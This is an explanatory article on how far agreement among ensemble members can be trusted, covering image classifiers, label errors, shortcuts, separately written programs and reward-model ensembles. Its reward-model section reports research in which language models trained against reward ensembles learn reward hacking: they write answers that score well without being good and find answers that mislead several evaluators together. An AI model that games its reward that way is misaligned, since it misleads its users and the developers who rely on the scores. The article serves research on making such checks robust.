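Suppose a ten-member ensemble sorts 10,000 images into two classes. On 9,950 of the images, the per-example error rate θ(x) has density 19(1 − θ)^18 and averages 5 percent. On the other 50, every member gives the same wrong answer. If the system answers only when all ten members agree, it accepts about 6,519 right answers and the 50 wrong ones, a risk of 0.76 percent.

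With 100 members, full agreement on the ordinary images is much rarer, because a single wrong vote breaks it. The system then accepts only about 1,589 right answers but still accepts all 50 wrong ones, so the risk rises to 3.1 percent.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Ten members: right / wrong | Risk | 100 members: right / wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members agree | 6,519 / 50 | 0.76% | 1,589 / 50 | 3.1% |
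| At least 90 percent agree | 8,847 / 50 | 0.56% | 8,613 / 50 | 0.58% |
| Majority wins, ties broken at random | 9,937 / 63 | 0.63% | 9,950 / 50 | 0.50% |

Requiring unanimity here gives a higher error rate than answering everything, because it refers thousands of ordinary images that the majority classified correctly and none of the 50 that it got wrong. A looser rule refers fewer of the correctly classified images, but any rule that accepts unanimous votes will accept all 50 errors.

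More votes give a better estimate of θ(x). If ten members all say "cat", an engineer can be 95 percent confident that at least 74 percent of all possible members would say the same. If 100 members all say "cat", that rises to 97 percent. With two classes, this means θ(x) is either below 0.03 or above 0.97. Further votes for "cat" move these bounds closer to 0 and 1, but the engineer needs the correct label to know which range θ(x) is in.

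Bernardino and Aparicio proved a similar limit for the spread of the members' outputs. Adding members makes it easier to tell which cases are noisier, but knowing this becomes less useful for predicting whether the answer is wrong. When the noise is three times as large in the noisier cases, knowing whether a case is noisier can change the probability of an error by at most 22 percentage points with 3 members and 1.3 points with 50.

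The accuracy of each classifier does not determine how often they are wrong together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example of two models with error rates of 10 and 5 percent. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.5 percent of cases, but they could both be wrong on as many as 5 percent.

### Wrong reference labels

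A test counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the reference label, so if the label is wrong, members can all be right about a picture and still appear to share an error. ImageNet has many pictures that could cause this, partly because its labels typically reflect the search query that found the photograph. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel the whole validation set. The annotators judged about 12 percent of the original labels incorrect and found nothing from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8 percent of the images. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can barely distinguish from the viper, and a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

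Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new annotations to examine the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers all got wrong. The annotators had reached a definite verdict on 1,833 of them.

| What the annotators found | Share of the 1,833 images |
|---|---|
| The original label is wrong | 61% |
| The label is right, but the image shows several labeled objects | 26% |
| The label is right, there is one labeled object, and no classifier names a class that is present | 11% |

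The last row is the clearest evidence of model error. It contains 204 images, or 0.4 percent of the validation set, which is close to the rate of 50 in 10,000 in the opening example. But Guo counted any wrong answer, so the classifiers may have chosen different wrong classes for some of these images. An ensemble of ten would also miss more images than a panel of 66, because fewer members could get each one right.

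Mislabeled images are far more likely than correctly labeled ones to be missed by every classifier. Guo's figures imply that about a fifth of the mislabeled images were missed by all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2 percent of the correctly labeled ones. Adding a classifier can help with a correctly labeled photograph of a bridge, because the new classifier may recognize the bridge, but that doesn't help if the photograph is labeled "pier", because "bridge" is then counted as an error.

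The share of label errors rises as the group of missed images shrinks. A single ResNet-50 network misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28 percent of those had wrong labels. Four models all misclassified the same 10.8 percent of the images, and 41.4 percent of those had wrong labels. This helps to explain why Meding and colleagues found that label errors had only a minor influence on the images that their 13 networks all missed. Those images made up 14.3 percent of the validation set, so by Guo's figures probably about a third of them had wrong labels.

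As classifiers become more accurate, they make fewer genuine errors, so wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. People disagree with only 0.8 percent of the labels in the CIFAR-10 test set. Yet in Guo's strictest tests with classifiers built on pre-trained networks, every classifier disagreed with the label on only 13 to 36 images, and about half of those labels were wrong.

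Label errors can make the risk of unanimous answers look too high. If 61 percent of the 50 images in the opening example had wrong labels, and the members were right about all of those, only about 20 true errors would remain, and the risk with ten unanimous members would be 0.30 percent instead of 0.76 percent. This is the best case, since the members could also be wrong about some of the mislabeled images.

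Label errors can also hide mistakes. Guo rescored the strongest of 103 models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images chosen for their difficulty, counting an answer as correct only if annotators had found that class in the image. This made 26 percent of the model's apparent errors correct and 13 percent of its apparent successes wrong. Its overall accuracy barely changed, from 64.3 to 65.3 percent.

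Even careful relabeling leaves some doubt about which errors belong to the models. Under an earlier relabeling of ImageNet, 69 percent of the 66 classifiers' shared failures have wrong original labels, instead of 61 percent. The two relabelings agree on only 86 percent of the validation images about whether the original label is right. Volkov and colleagues also note that their annotators were not wildlife experts and saw model suggestions while labeling, which may have influenced them. The new labels could therefore treat a mistake shared by many models as correct.

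Agreement among classifiers can't show where their errors come from. *Spectral classification of OB-type stars using tree-based ensemble methods* (2026) reports correlations of 0.84 or more between the predictions of different algorithms, and takes this as a sign that the remaining errors come mostly from stars near the boundary between two types or from inconsistent labels. But these correlations cover all the predictions, not just the errors. The predictions of accurate classifiers would be strongly correlated because they all follow the true types, and the predictions of classifiers that make the same mistakes would be correlated too.

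### Several objects and odd views

A correct label is not always the only reasonable answer. One ImageNet photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a cell phone. If every member answered "keyboard", the test would record a unanimous error, although no one could tell from the picture which object the label refers to. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in a third of the validation images. Whether such an answer is really a mistake depends on the use. Naming a different object matters little when sorting holiday photographs, but a system that has to find one particular object has failed if it names another.

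Meding and colleagues ran two studies with human participants to find out what distinguishes the images that networks always misclassify. In one, nine people looked at pairs of photographs and had to tell which one all the networks had classified correctly and which one they had all misclassified. The participants were right 81 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 72 to 89 percent. Two of the participants knew nothing about research on such networks. The participants also tended to misjudge the same pairs, with an average error consistency of 0.59.

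People can therefore often tell that an image will cause trouble, even when the networks' votes don't show it. To find out what they might be noticing, Meding and colleagues asked eight people about 300 photographs. A third were images every network got right, a third were images every network got wrong, and the rest had mixed results. The participants counted the categories of object in each photograph, judged whether one category was the main one, and rated how unusual the presentation was, for example in the objects' viewpoint, size or position.

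| Participants' judgment | Networks' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear main category | 64% |
| Possibly a main category | 44% |
| No main category | 37% |
| Normal presentation | 61% |
| Slightly odd presentation | 55% |
| Very odd presentation | 34% |

These percentages apply to a sample with equal numbers from each group, not to ImageNet as a whole. Accuracy also fell as the number of categories rose, with a correlation of −0.37. Meding and colleagues found the same pattern whether or not they included images with suspected label errors, so bad labels alone do not explain it. But the participants agreed only moderately on what counted as odd, and the researchers concluded that no single factor accounts for the difference between the groups.

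Whether the networks all succeed or all fail also depends on the subject of the photograph. About 60 percent of the bird images were ones that every network got right, and fewer than 5 percent were ones that every network got wrong. For tools, containers and miscellaneous objects, the shares were 20 and 10 percent. Some inputs may also contain too little information for any member of the ensemble to classify them correctly, like the brain scans on which the bleeding was extremely faint.

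### Cases rare in training

Ensemble members trained on the same data lack the same examples. Suppose one input in 50,000 shows some unusual kind of object, and the training set is a random sample of 50,000 inputs. There is about a 37 percent chance that the training set contains no examples of that kind of object, and training more members on the same set would not fix this gap.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) develops this idea into a theory that the main obstacle to accuracy is a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, rather than noise in the labels. Together, these cases make up a sizable share of many data sets. If a training set contains only one example of some rare kind, a classifier has to memorize that example to handle similar ones later.

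To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much individual test images depend on individual training images. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70 percent of the training images. For a training image i and a test image j, they then compared the networks that had seen i with those that had not:

influence of i on j = P(right on j | i in the training set) − P(right on j | i left out).

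The influence of a training image on a test image is how much including the training image lowers the test image's error rate θ. A test image was counted if some training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on it and was one that networks had to memorize. ImageNet had 1,462 such test images, about 3 percent of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. CIFAR-100, where 4,000 networks were trained, had 888, or about 9 percent. Handwritten digits, which vary much less, had only 33 in a test set of 10,000.

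They then removed the influential images, at most 1,015, from the CIFAR-100 training set and trained new networks. Average accuracy on the 888 dependent test images fell from 72 to 45 percent, while accuracy on the whole test set fell only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. The average error rate on those 888 images was then above one half, so at least some of them must have become hard examples.

Changing the network's design would not necessarily help. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found that different architectures memorized many of the same training images and yielded many of the same influential pairs of training and test images. However, part of the effect comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80 percent of the pairs had a smaller influence, and most of those were similar-looking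 images from different sources.

A recent experiment also supports the theory. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes training a network on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images. When an added penalty prevented memorization, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Results for the more common classes were mixed.

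If the training data contained no examples of an object, the ensemble's members might choose different wrong classes and split the vote. They all make the same error only if something else leads them to the same answer, such as the object's close resemblance to a common class or a misleading cue in the picture.

### Shared shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that usually predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. For example, a network might learn to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them. It would then do well on most photographs and fail on a land bird standing by a lake. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many apparently separate failures of neural networks are symptoms of relying on shortcuts.

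Separately trained networks can all learn the same shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows this with artificial images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either part is enough to determine the class. Networks of four architectures all learned to use only the digit. Randomly replacing the photographs did not affect their performance, but randomly replacing the digits reduced it to chance. If the digit indicated one class and the photograph the other, all four networks would probably choose the digit's class.

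In one data set from the same work, each input had a simple but unreliable cue and several more complicated ones that were fully reliable. Every network relied only on the simple cue, and they all misclassified the same inputs. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks were therefore no more accurate than single networks, which were right 75 percent of the time. In a related test with more training data, networks of this kind could learn the complicated cues almost perfectly once the simple cue was removed, so they were not too weak to use them.

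Voting did help on another data set, where all the cues were equally simple and reliable. Networks with different starting weights learned different cues, and they made different errors because there was too little training data for any of them to learn its cue well. Single networks were again right about 75 percent of the time, but ensembles of five did roughly 15 percent better and ensembles of ten roughly 20 percent better. Random seeds can therefore produce useful disagreement when several cues are equally easy to learn, but may produce very little when one cue is much easier than the rest.

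Natural photographs can mislead many models in the same way. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 photographs with multiple-choice questions in which some feature suggests a wrong answer. A person walking with ski poles, for example, may appear to be skiing. They tested 15 models that answer questions about images. The models scored between 15.3 and 37.9 percent, below the 40.7 percent expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64.0 and 85.5 percent.

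Scores below chance suggest that the misleading features drew the models toward wrong answers. But Yang and colleagues chose the photographs from questions that GPT-4o, one of the 15 models, had already answered incorrectly, so its score is unrepresentative. On newly generated images with the same misleading features, GPT-4o's score rose from 15.3 to 47.0 percent, a larger increase than any other model's. The other models' low scores are better evidence of shared shortcuts, although they do not show how often all 15 chose the same wrong answer.

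At least some of these failures were model errors, because the photographs contained the information needed to answer correctly. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for misleading features and describe them before answering, and its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1 to 41.9 percent.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Ensembles often disagree more on inputs unlike their training data. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023) explains that training does little to constrain a network's output on such inputs. A network trained only on handwritten digits may classify a picture of a shoe as a "2" with complete confidence. Another may classify it as a different digit with equal confidence, and their disagreement is a sign that the predictions are unreliable.

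But this only works if the members extend what they learned in different ways. Suppose each member draws a straight line between a cluster of red points on the left and a cluster of blue points on the right. The lines tilt slightly differently, so they spread apart far above and below the clusters, and the members disagree about points there. But a point far to the right of the blue cluster is on the blue side of every line, so the members would all classify it as blue, even if it had little in common with the training data.

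*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) describes the same weakness in ensembles of networks that stand in for engineering simulations. Measuring disagreement does not directly compare a new input with the training inputs, so engineers have to test whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs. Members that have converged on similar solutions will disagree little even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

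Results are mixed under distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* reports an encouraging case, in which three networks that outline tumors disagreed more on artificially corrupted brain scans, while a single network's confidence did not change. But the disagreement was still small, so its rise was more informative than any fixed threshold. Artificial corruption is also only a substitute for the differences between real hospitals and patients.

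When networks are tested on drawings, most of the answers they agree on can be wrong. As described earlier, pairs of networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons were wrong on 67 percent of the images but disagreed on only 21 percent, so they agreed on 79 percent. Both could have been right on at most 33 percent, so they chose the same wrong class on at least 46 percent, which is at least 58 percent of the images they agreed on.

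Networks also tend to fail on the same images when those images differ from their training data. Meding and colleagues cite earlier tests on three sets of such images, in which the error consistency between networks was 0.48, 0.62 and 0.67. Their own networks scored around 0.7 on ordinary ImageNet images. The comparison is rough because the tests used different networks, but the errors on the unfamiliar images were clearly not independent.

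Agreement may still be useful for comparing average performance on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) examines estimates of accuracy based on agreement. In theory, these estimates require a calibrated ensemble, but calibration was very poor on artistic versions of ImageNet classes and even worse on microscope images of cells. The estimates still ranked performance almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.926 on the artistic images and 0.979 on the cells.

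People can also deliberately choose inputs that make a classifier fail. These adversarial inputs sometimes transfer, which means that they fool networks other than the one they were designed for. Meding and colleagues mention several earlier findings of this kind and relate them to evidence that different networks have very similar boundaries between classes. The figure of 50 in 10,000 describes hard examples that arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds an input that fools every member can submit it repeatedly. The risk measured on an ordinary test set would then be a poor guide to the risk in use.

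### When difficult inputs split the vote

Many difficult inputs do divide the members, and a split vote can then prevent an error. In the opening example, a single member is wrong on about 547 of the 10,000 images. Majority voting reduces that to 63 errors, and accepting only answers with at least nine of ten votes reduces it to 50, so most of the improvement comes from voting. Referring the answers with fewer than nine votes sends about 1,100 images to a person to avoid 13 errors, or roughly 85 images for each error avoided.

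Referral looks so inefficient here because very few images in the example have θ(x) near one half. In the brain scan study, by contrast, a radiologist reviewing only the scans on which the classifiers disagreed would have found an error in about a third of them.

It is also less common for all members of an ensemble to be wrong together than for most of them to be wrong. Of the 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of Guo's 66 classifiers missed, all 66 missed 1,892. On the other two thirds, at least one classifier gave the original label. But to use such a weak signal, a system would have to treat a single dissenting vote among 66 as a warning, and it would then refer many easy images too.

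People may well be able to settle the cases on which the networks disagree. Meding and colleagues looked at 607 images on which their networks had mixed results and which four people had classified in a laboratory study. All four people gave the same answer on 513 of them, or 85 percent. Such images are hard for the networks but not especially ambiguous to people, so they are good candidates for human review.

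Some images that nearly all classifiers in one group get wrong divide a different group. From the 5,735 images that most of the 66 classifiers missed, Guo selected 444 that both relabelings confirmed as showing only their labeled class. At most 16 of the 66 classifiers got each of these images right. Another 36 models, trained on images paired with text or on much larger image collections, got them right 44 percent of the time on average.

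## Do more varied members make agreement more reliable?

Models trained on other data often recognized photographs that most of Guo's 66 classifiers missed, so the members of a mixed ensemble would disagree on many of them. Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every member from the same procedure and gives each input a single error rate θ(x), so it does not cover mixed ensembles. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to members that come from different procedures.

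### When two procedures find different inputs hard

Suppose engineers draw one member from procedure A and another from procedure B. Each procedure has its own per-example error rate, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), with averages p_A and p_B. On a given input the two members err independently, so both are wrong with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). On a random input,

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

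The covariance, Cov, is the average of (θ_A(x) − p_A)(θ_B(x) − p_B). It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both procedures, and negative if inputs hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When A and B are the same procedure, the covariance equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. Two different procedures can have a negative covariance, and joint errors are then rarer than if the members' errors were independent.

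In an earlier example, θ(x) was 0.02 for nine inputs in ten and 0.82 for the tenth. Suppose there are two classes, and B has the same pattern as A but not necessarily the same hard inputs.

| Pair of members | Both wrong | Agree | Risk when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 6.8% | 93.5% | 7.2% |
| One from each, half the hard inputs in common | 3.6% | 87.1% | 4.1% |
| Independent errors | 1.0% | 82.0% | 1.2% |
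| One from each, no hard inputs in common | 0.4% | 80.7% | 0.4% |

Every member here is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, so only the overlap between their errors differs. When the errors overlap less, agreement is more reliable, but the members also agree less often.

Negative covariance is possible in practice, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see no way to justify assuming it in a real application. In *Modelling software design diversity*, they describe two calculations from experimental programs, one with positive covariance and one with negative. They call the negative case rather contrived.

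Mixing procedures can help even when the covariance is positive. Since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. But if B is much less accurate than A, a mixed pair can fail together more often than two members from A. For example, if A is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, B is wrong on 20 percent, and all errors are independent, an AB pair fails together on 2 percent of inputs and an AA pair on only 1 percent.

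Littlewood and Miller proved that when procedures are equally good, spreading members evenly across them minimizes the chance that all members fail. With five members and procedures A, B and C, AABBC is better than AAABC. They found no comparably simple rule for a majority vote of three, where variety can increase errors.

Variety can make an ensemble's majority vote less accurate but its agreement count more informative. Bax's three classifiers are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs, but always in pairs, so their majority is wrong on 15 percent. Suppose that they come from procedures A, B and C respectively, and that members from the same procedure fail on exactly the same inputs. Three members from A would be wrong together on only 10 percent, but their votes would never split, even when they were wrong. The mixed ensemble is never unanimously wrong, so a system that referred every split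 vote would make no errors.

### Programs written separately

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports how often separately written programs fail together. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with a reference program's.

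The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Even programs written at different universities failed together. One from Virginia and one from California both failed on 325 inputs, when independent failures would have overlapped on about two.

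However, no more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. Littlewood and colleagues add that voting groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision used here. This fault made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times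 because of this and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. The overlap between two programs' failures can therefore vary widely even when they share a mistake.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes another experiment, which had fewer shared faults. Less than 12 percent of the 61 faults in its 20 programs were correlated, but these affected as many as 14 programs, enough to outvote the other six if all 14 gave the same wrong output. Most of the shared faults were trivial, though, and proper testing would have found them easily.

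### Programs written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI systems. The programs came from 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and went on to the million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent.

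Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Some programs written by a Gemini model failed instead because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when numbers are compared with limited precision.

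Using different agents did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agent systems and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system. Results were similar for pairs written in different programming languages, at 81 of 146 (55%).

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. Of these groups, 11,844 had no failures. But one program with 10,469 failures accounts for much of this improvement. Without it, the averages would be about 173 for single programs and 123 for groups of three.

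The totals also imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, most likely because of the circle mistake. Any group with at least two of these programs fails on all 419. In 816 groups, all three members come from the 18, so they would probably agree on the same wrong output. A majority vote of all 48 programs would have been right on every input, because 30 of them did not share the failure.

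A broader study found larger differences between models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They counted a problem as solved only if the program passed every test. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average share solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain they calculated for programs that fail independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was below 30 percent of that calculated for independent failures. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Even when programs failed on different tests, the underlying mistakes were often the same.

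### Sources of variety in trained classifiers

Classifiers can differ in their random seeds, training data, architecture or pre-training, but a visible difference in design does not guarantee different errors. Meding and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, changing the networks' architecture made their errors no less consistent with one another than changing the seed did. Engineers therefore need to measure how the members behave.

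Theisen, Kim and colleagues, in *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023), compare how often members disagree with how often they are wrong. If D is the share of inputs on which two random members disagree and p is the average error rate, the disagreement-error ratio is D/p. They also define the ensemble improvement rate as the fraction of a single member's errors that a majority vote removes, (p − p_vote)/p, where p_vote is the error rate of the vote. For K classes, they proved that

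D/p ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) · D/p − (3K − 4)/K,

provided that hard examples are not too common, a condition close to the one Eckhardt and Lee used. If members are wrong on 10 percent of inputs but disagree on only 2 percent, voting can remove at most a fifth of their errors.

With two classes, if one member is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is 1 − D/(2p). When the ratio D/p is below 1, the second member is therefore also wrong on more than half of the examples the first gets wrong. With more classes the chance is at least this high, although the members may give different wrong answers.

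Theisen and colleagues found low ratios in networks with more than enough capacity to fit every training example. For simple classifiers trained by bagging, both the ratio and the benefit of voting peaked when the classifiers were just large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and fell as the classifiers grew larger. Training each member on a different sample did not prevent the decline. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting points showed a similar pattern.

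Separate pre-training did not produce a high ratio either. Theisen and colleagues took 25 BERT language models, each pre-trained from different starting weights, and trained them all on each of seven language tasks. The ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting brought little improvement.

Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, did not show the same decline. A tree stops growing once it fits its own sample of the data perfectly, so allowing more branches has no effect after that. Bayesian ensembles, which draw networks at random and favor those that fit the data well without requiring a perfect fit, also had ratios above 1. The ratio shows how much voting can improve on the members, which may be less accurate to begin with, so an ensemble with a high ratio is not necessarily accurate.

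### Reward models

The source of variety matters for reward models, networks that score a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers use the scores to choose among several answers or to train the language model. Both uses can produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. If reward models make different errors, an ensemble of them should be harder to exploit than a single one.

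Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with T5, an open language model from Google. For each of three sizes, they pre-trained five copies that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task, using different seeds. The 25 reward models for each size and task had similar accuracy on ordinary data. But when two models from different pre-training runs each chose the best of 16 answers on the summarization or dialogue task, they picked different ones more than half the time.

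Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models to pick summaries written by a language model, then used a larger reward model to compare those picks with ordinary summaries from the same language model. Ensembles whose members had different pre-training seeds did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

| Reward model used to choose | Chosen summary preferred |
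|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pre-training seeds | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share some of their errors. A separate evaluator that had not seen that data also favored ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking when the reward models were used for training.

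All members shared some errors, even when they were pre-trained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues used an ensemble to train a chat assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the ensemble rewarded quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it rewarded factual accuracy. The single reward models had similar effects, so averaging their scores could not correct the problem.

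Eisenstein and colleagues also tried lowering an answer's score when the reward models disagreed about it, but this was rarely much better than averaging the scores. One likely reason is that the models did not disagree about the errors they shared, so the penalty missed them. Training against a reward model also makes such errors more common, because it pushes the language model toward answers that score well. The kind of answer that every member overrates might be rare in a fixed test set but common after training.

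Later work also found that variety helps less when errors are shared. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models reduces reward hacking if their errors are unbiased, meaning that they cancel out on average. Errors inherited from a common base model do not cancel out. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation costs. If the random errors in m models' scores all have the same variance and a correlation of η between each pair, the models together are as accurate as

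m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent models, and ten with a correlation of 0.25 are worth 3.1. However many models there are, they are never worth more than 1/η independent ones.

Using different model families may not be enough to make agreement reliable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the average judgment of four evaluator models from different families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the language model still found answers that misled the evaluators as a group. One of the four evaluators was the language model itself, so they were not entirely separate from the model being trained.

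Other researchers have tried to reduce the compute that reward ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share most of their weights and differ only in a final layer or in small added modules. Of the two, the added modules worked better against reward hacking. But members that share a pre-trained network cannot benefit from separate pre-training, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

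### Training members to disagree

Engineers can also reward disagreement during training. They do this on unlabeled inputs, because every member should give the same right answer on labeled examples. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a method called Agree to Disagree, which trains members to fit the labeled data while disagreeing on unlabeled inputs of an unfamiliar kind. The paper also presents a version that needs no separate unlabeled set.

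With two classes, a suitable penalty for two members that give the first class probabilities p and q is

−ln[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)].

The expression in brackets is the chance that the members would disagree if each picked a class at random according to its own probabilities. The penalty is 1.71 if both members give the same class a probability of 0.9, and falls to 0.20 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. Training minimizes the ordinary error on labeled examples plus some multiple of the average penalty on unlabeled ones.

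Penalizing members for agreeing on unlabeled images can help when they would otherwise all learn the same shortcut. In the earlier experiment with images that joined a digit to a photograph, every network used only the digit. Suppose engineers add unlabeled images in which the digit and the photograph indicate different classes. Two members that both use the digit would agree on these images and incur a high penalty. If one learned to use the photograph instead, they could lower the penalty without losing accuracy on the labeled data. Their disagreement would then reveal images in which the two cues conflict.

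Forcing members to disagree on an unlabeled set causes errors when the set contains ordinary inputs. When two members disagree, at least one is wrong, so forcing them to disagree on 20 percent of ordinary inputs would make their average error rate on ordinary inputs at least 10 percent, even if all of those inputs were easy. A system that referred split votes to a person would also refer that 20 percent.

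*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) describes a way to limit this drawback when the unlabeled set mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The aim is for members to disagree only on the unfamiliar ones. Ideally, each member labels familiar inputs correctly but gives all unfamiliar inputs one fixed label, which differs from member to member. Regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, helps to confine disagreement to the unfamiliar inputs. If it is too weak, the members will also disagree on familiar inputs, and if it is too strong, they will agree on unfamiliar ones.

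*Something for (almost) nothing* (2023) gives a bound on an ensemble's error. The bound improves as the ensemble's training error falls and as its members' predictions on unlabeled data become more varied. But too much variation may mean that the members have memorized both the training data and the unlabeled data and will do poorly on new inputs.

Experimental results differ on how much encouraging variety during training helps. Theisen and colleagues cite earlier work in which it brought little benefit. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar images on three collections of small photographs. They rewarded variety on images unlike the training data, and found this especially useful when members shared some of their weights. Such members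 probably vary less to start with, which could explain part of the difference in results.

Engineers also do not know which unlabeled inputs are the rare hard examples, so they cannot apply the penalty to those alone. Suppose the unlabeled set resembles the earlier test set, in which all members gave the same wrong answer on 50 of 10,000 images. Disagreement could then expose an error on only half a percent of the images in the penalty's average. Training could reduce the penalty far more by creating disagreement on the other 99.5 percent, most of which the members already classify correctly.

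## How reliable is agreement among language models?

The votes in an ensemble can all come from one language model that answers the same question many times, a method researchers call self-consistency. They can also come from several models, usually from different companies, that each answer once. The agreement count measures how consistently the model answers in the first method, and how many models give the same answer in the second.

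### One model asked many times

When all the votes come from one model, θ(x) is the probability that this model gets question x wrong, and the agreement count reflects how consistently it gives its usual answer. That consistency can be a well-calibrated guide to accuracy and still leave many errors uncorrected. Suppose a model answers each of 200 questions many times. On 100 of them, 95 percent of its answers to each question agree, and the usual answer is right on 95 questions. On the other 100, 55 percent agree, and the usual answer is right on 55. Agreement matches accuracy in both groups, but the majority answer is wrong on 50 questions, and asking the same model more times won't correct it. A different model might get some of those 50 right.

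Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared the two methods using Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Across five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of three sizes, and 0.47 for models from different families.

On the 30 problems of AIME-2024, a US mathematics competition, the most common of 32 answers from Qwen was right 43.3 percent of the time. A vote of the four models, with one answer each, was right 70.0 percent of the time. Part of that gap comes from the strength of the other models, since removing Qwen raised the panel's accuracy to about 77 percent. In a fairer test, Liu sampled each of the four models several times, averaged the results, and compared them with mixed panels of the same size. The mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points more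 accurate on AIME-2024. On AIME-2025 and a set of science questions, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

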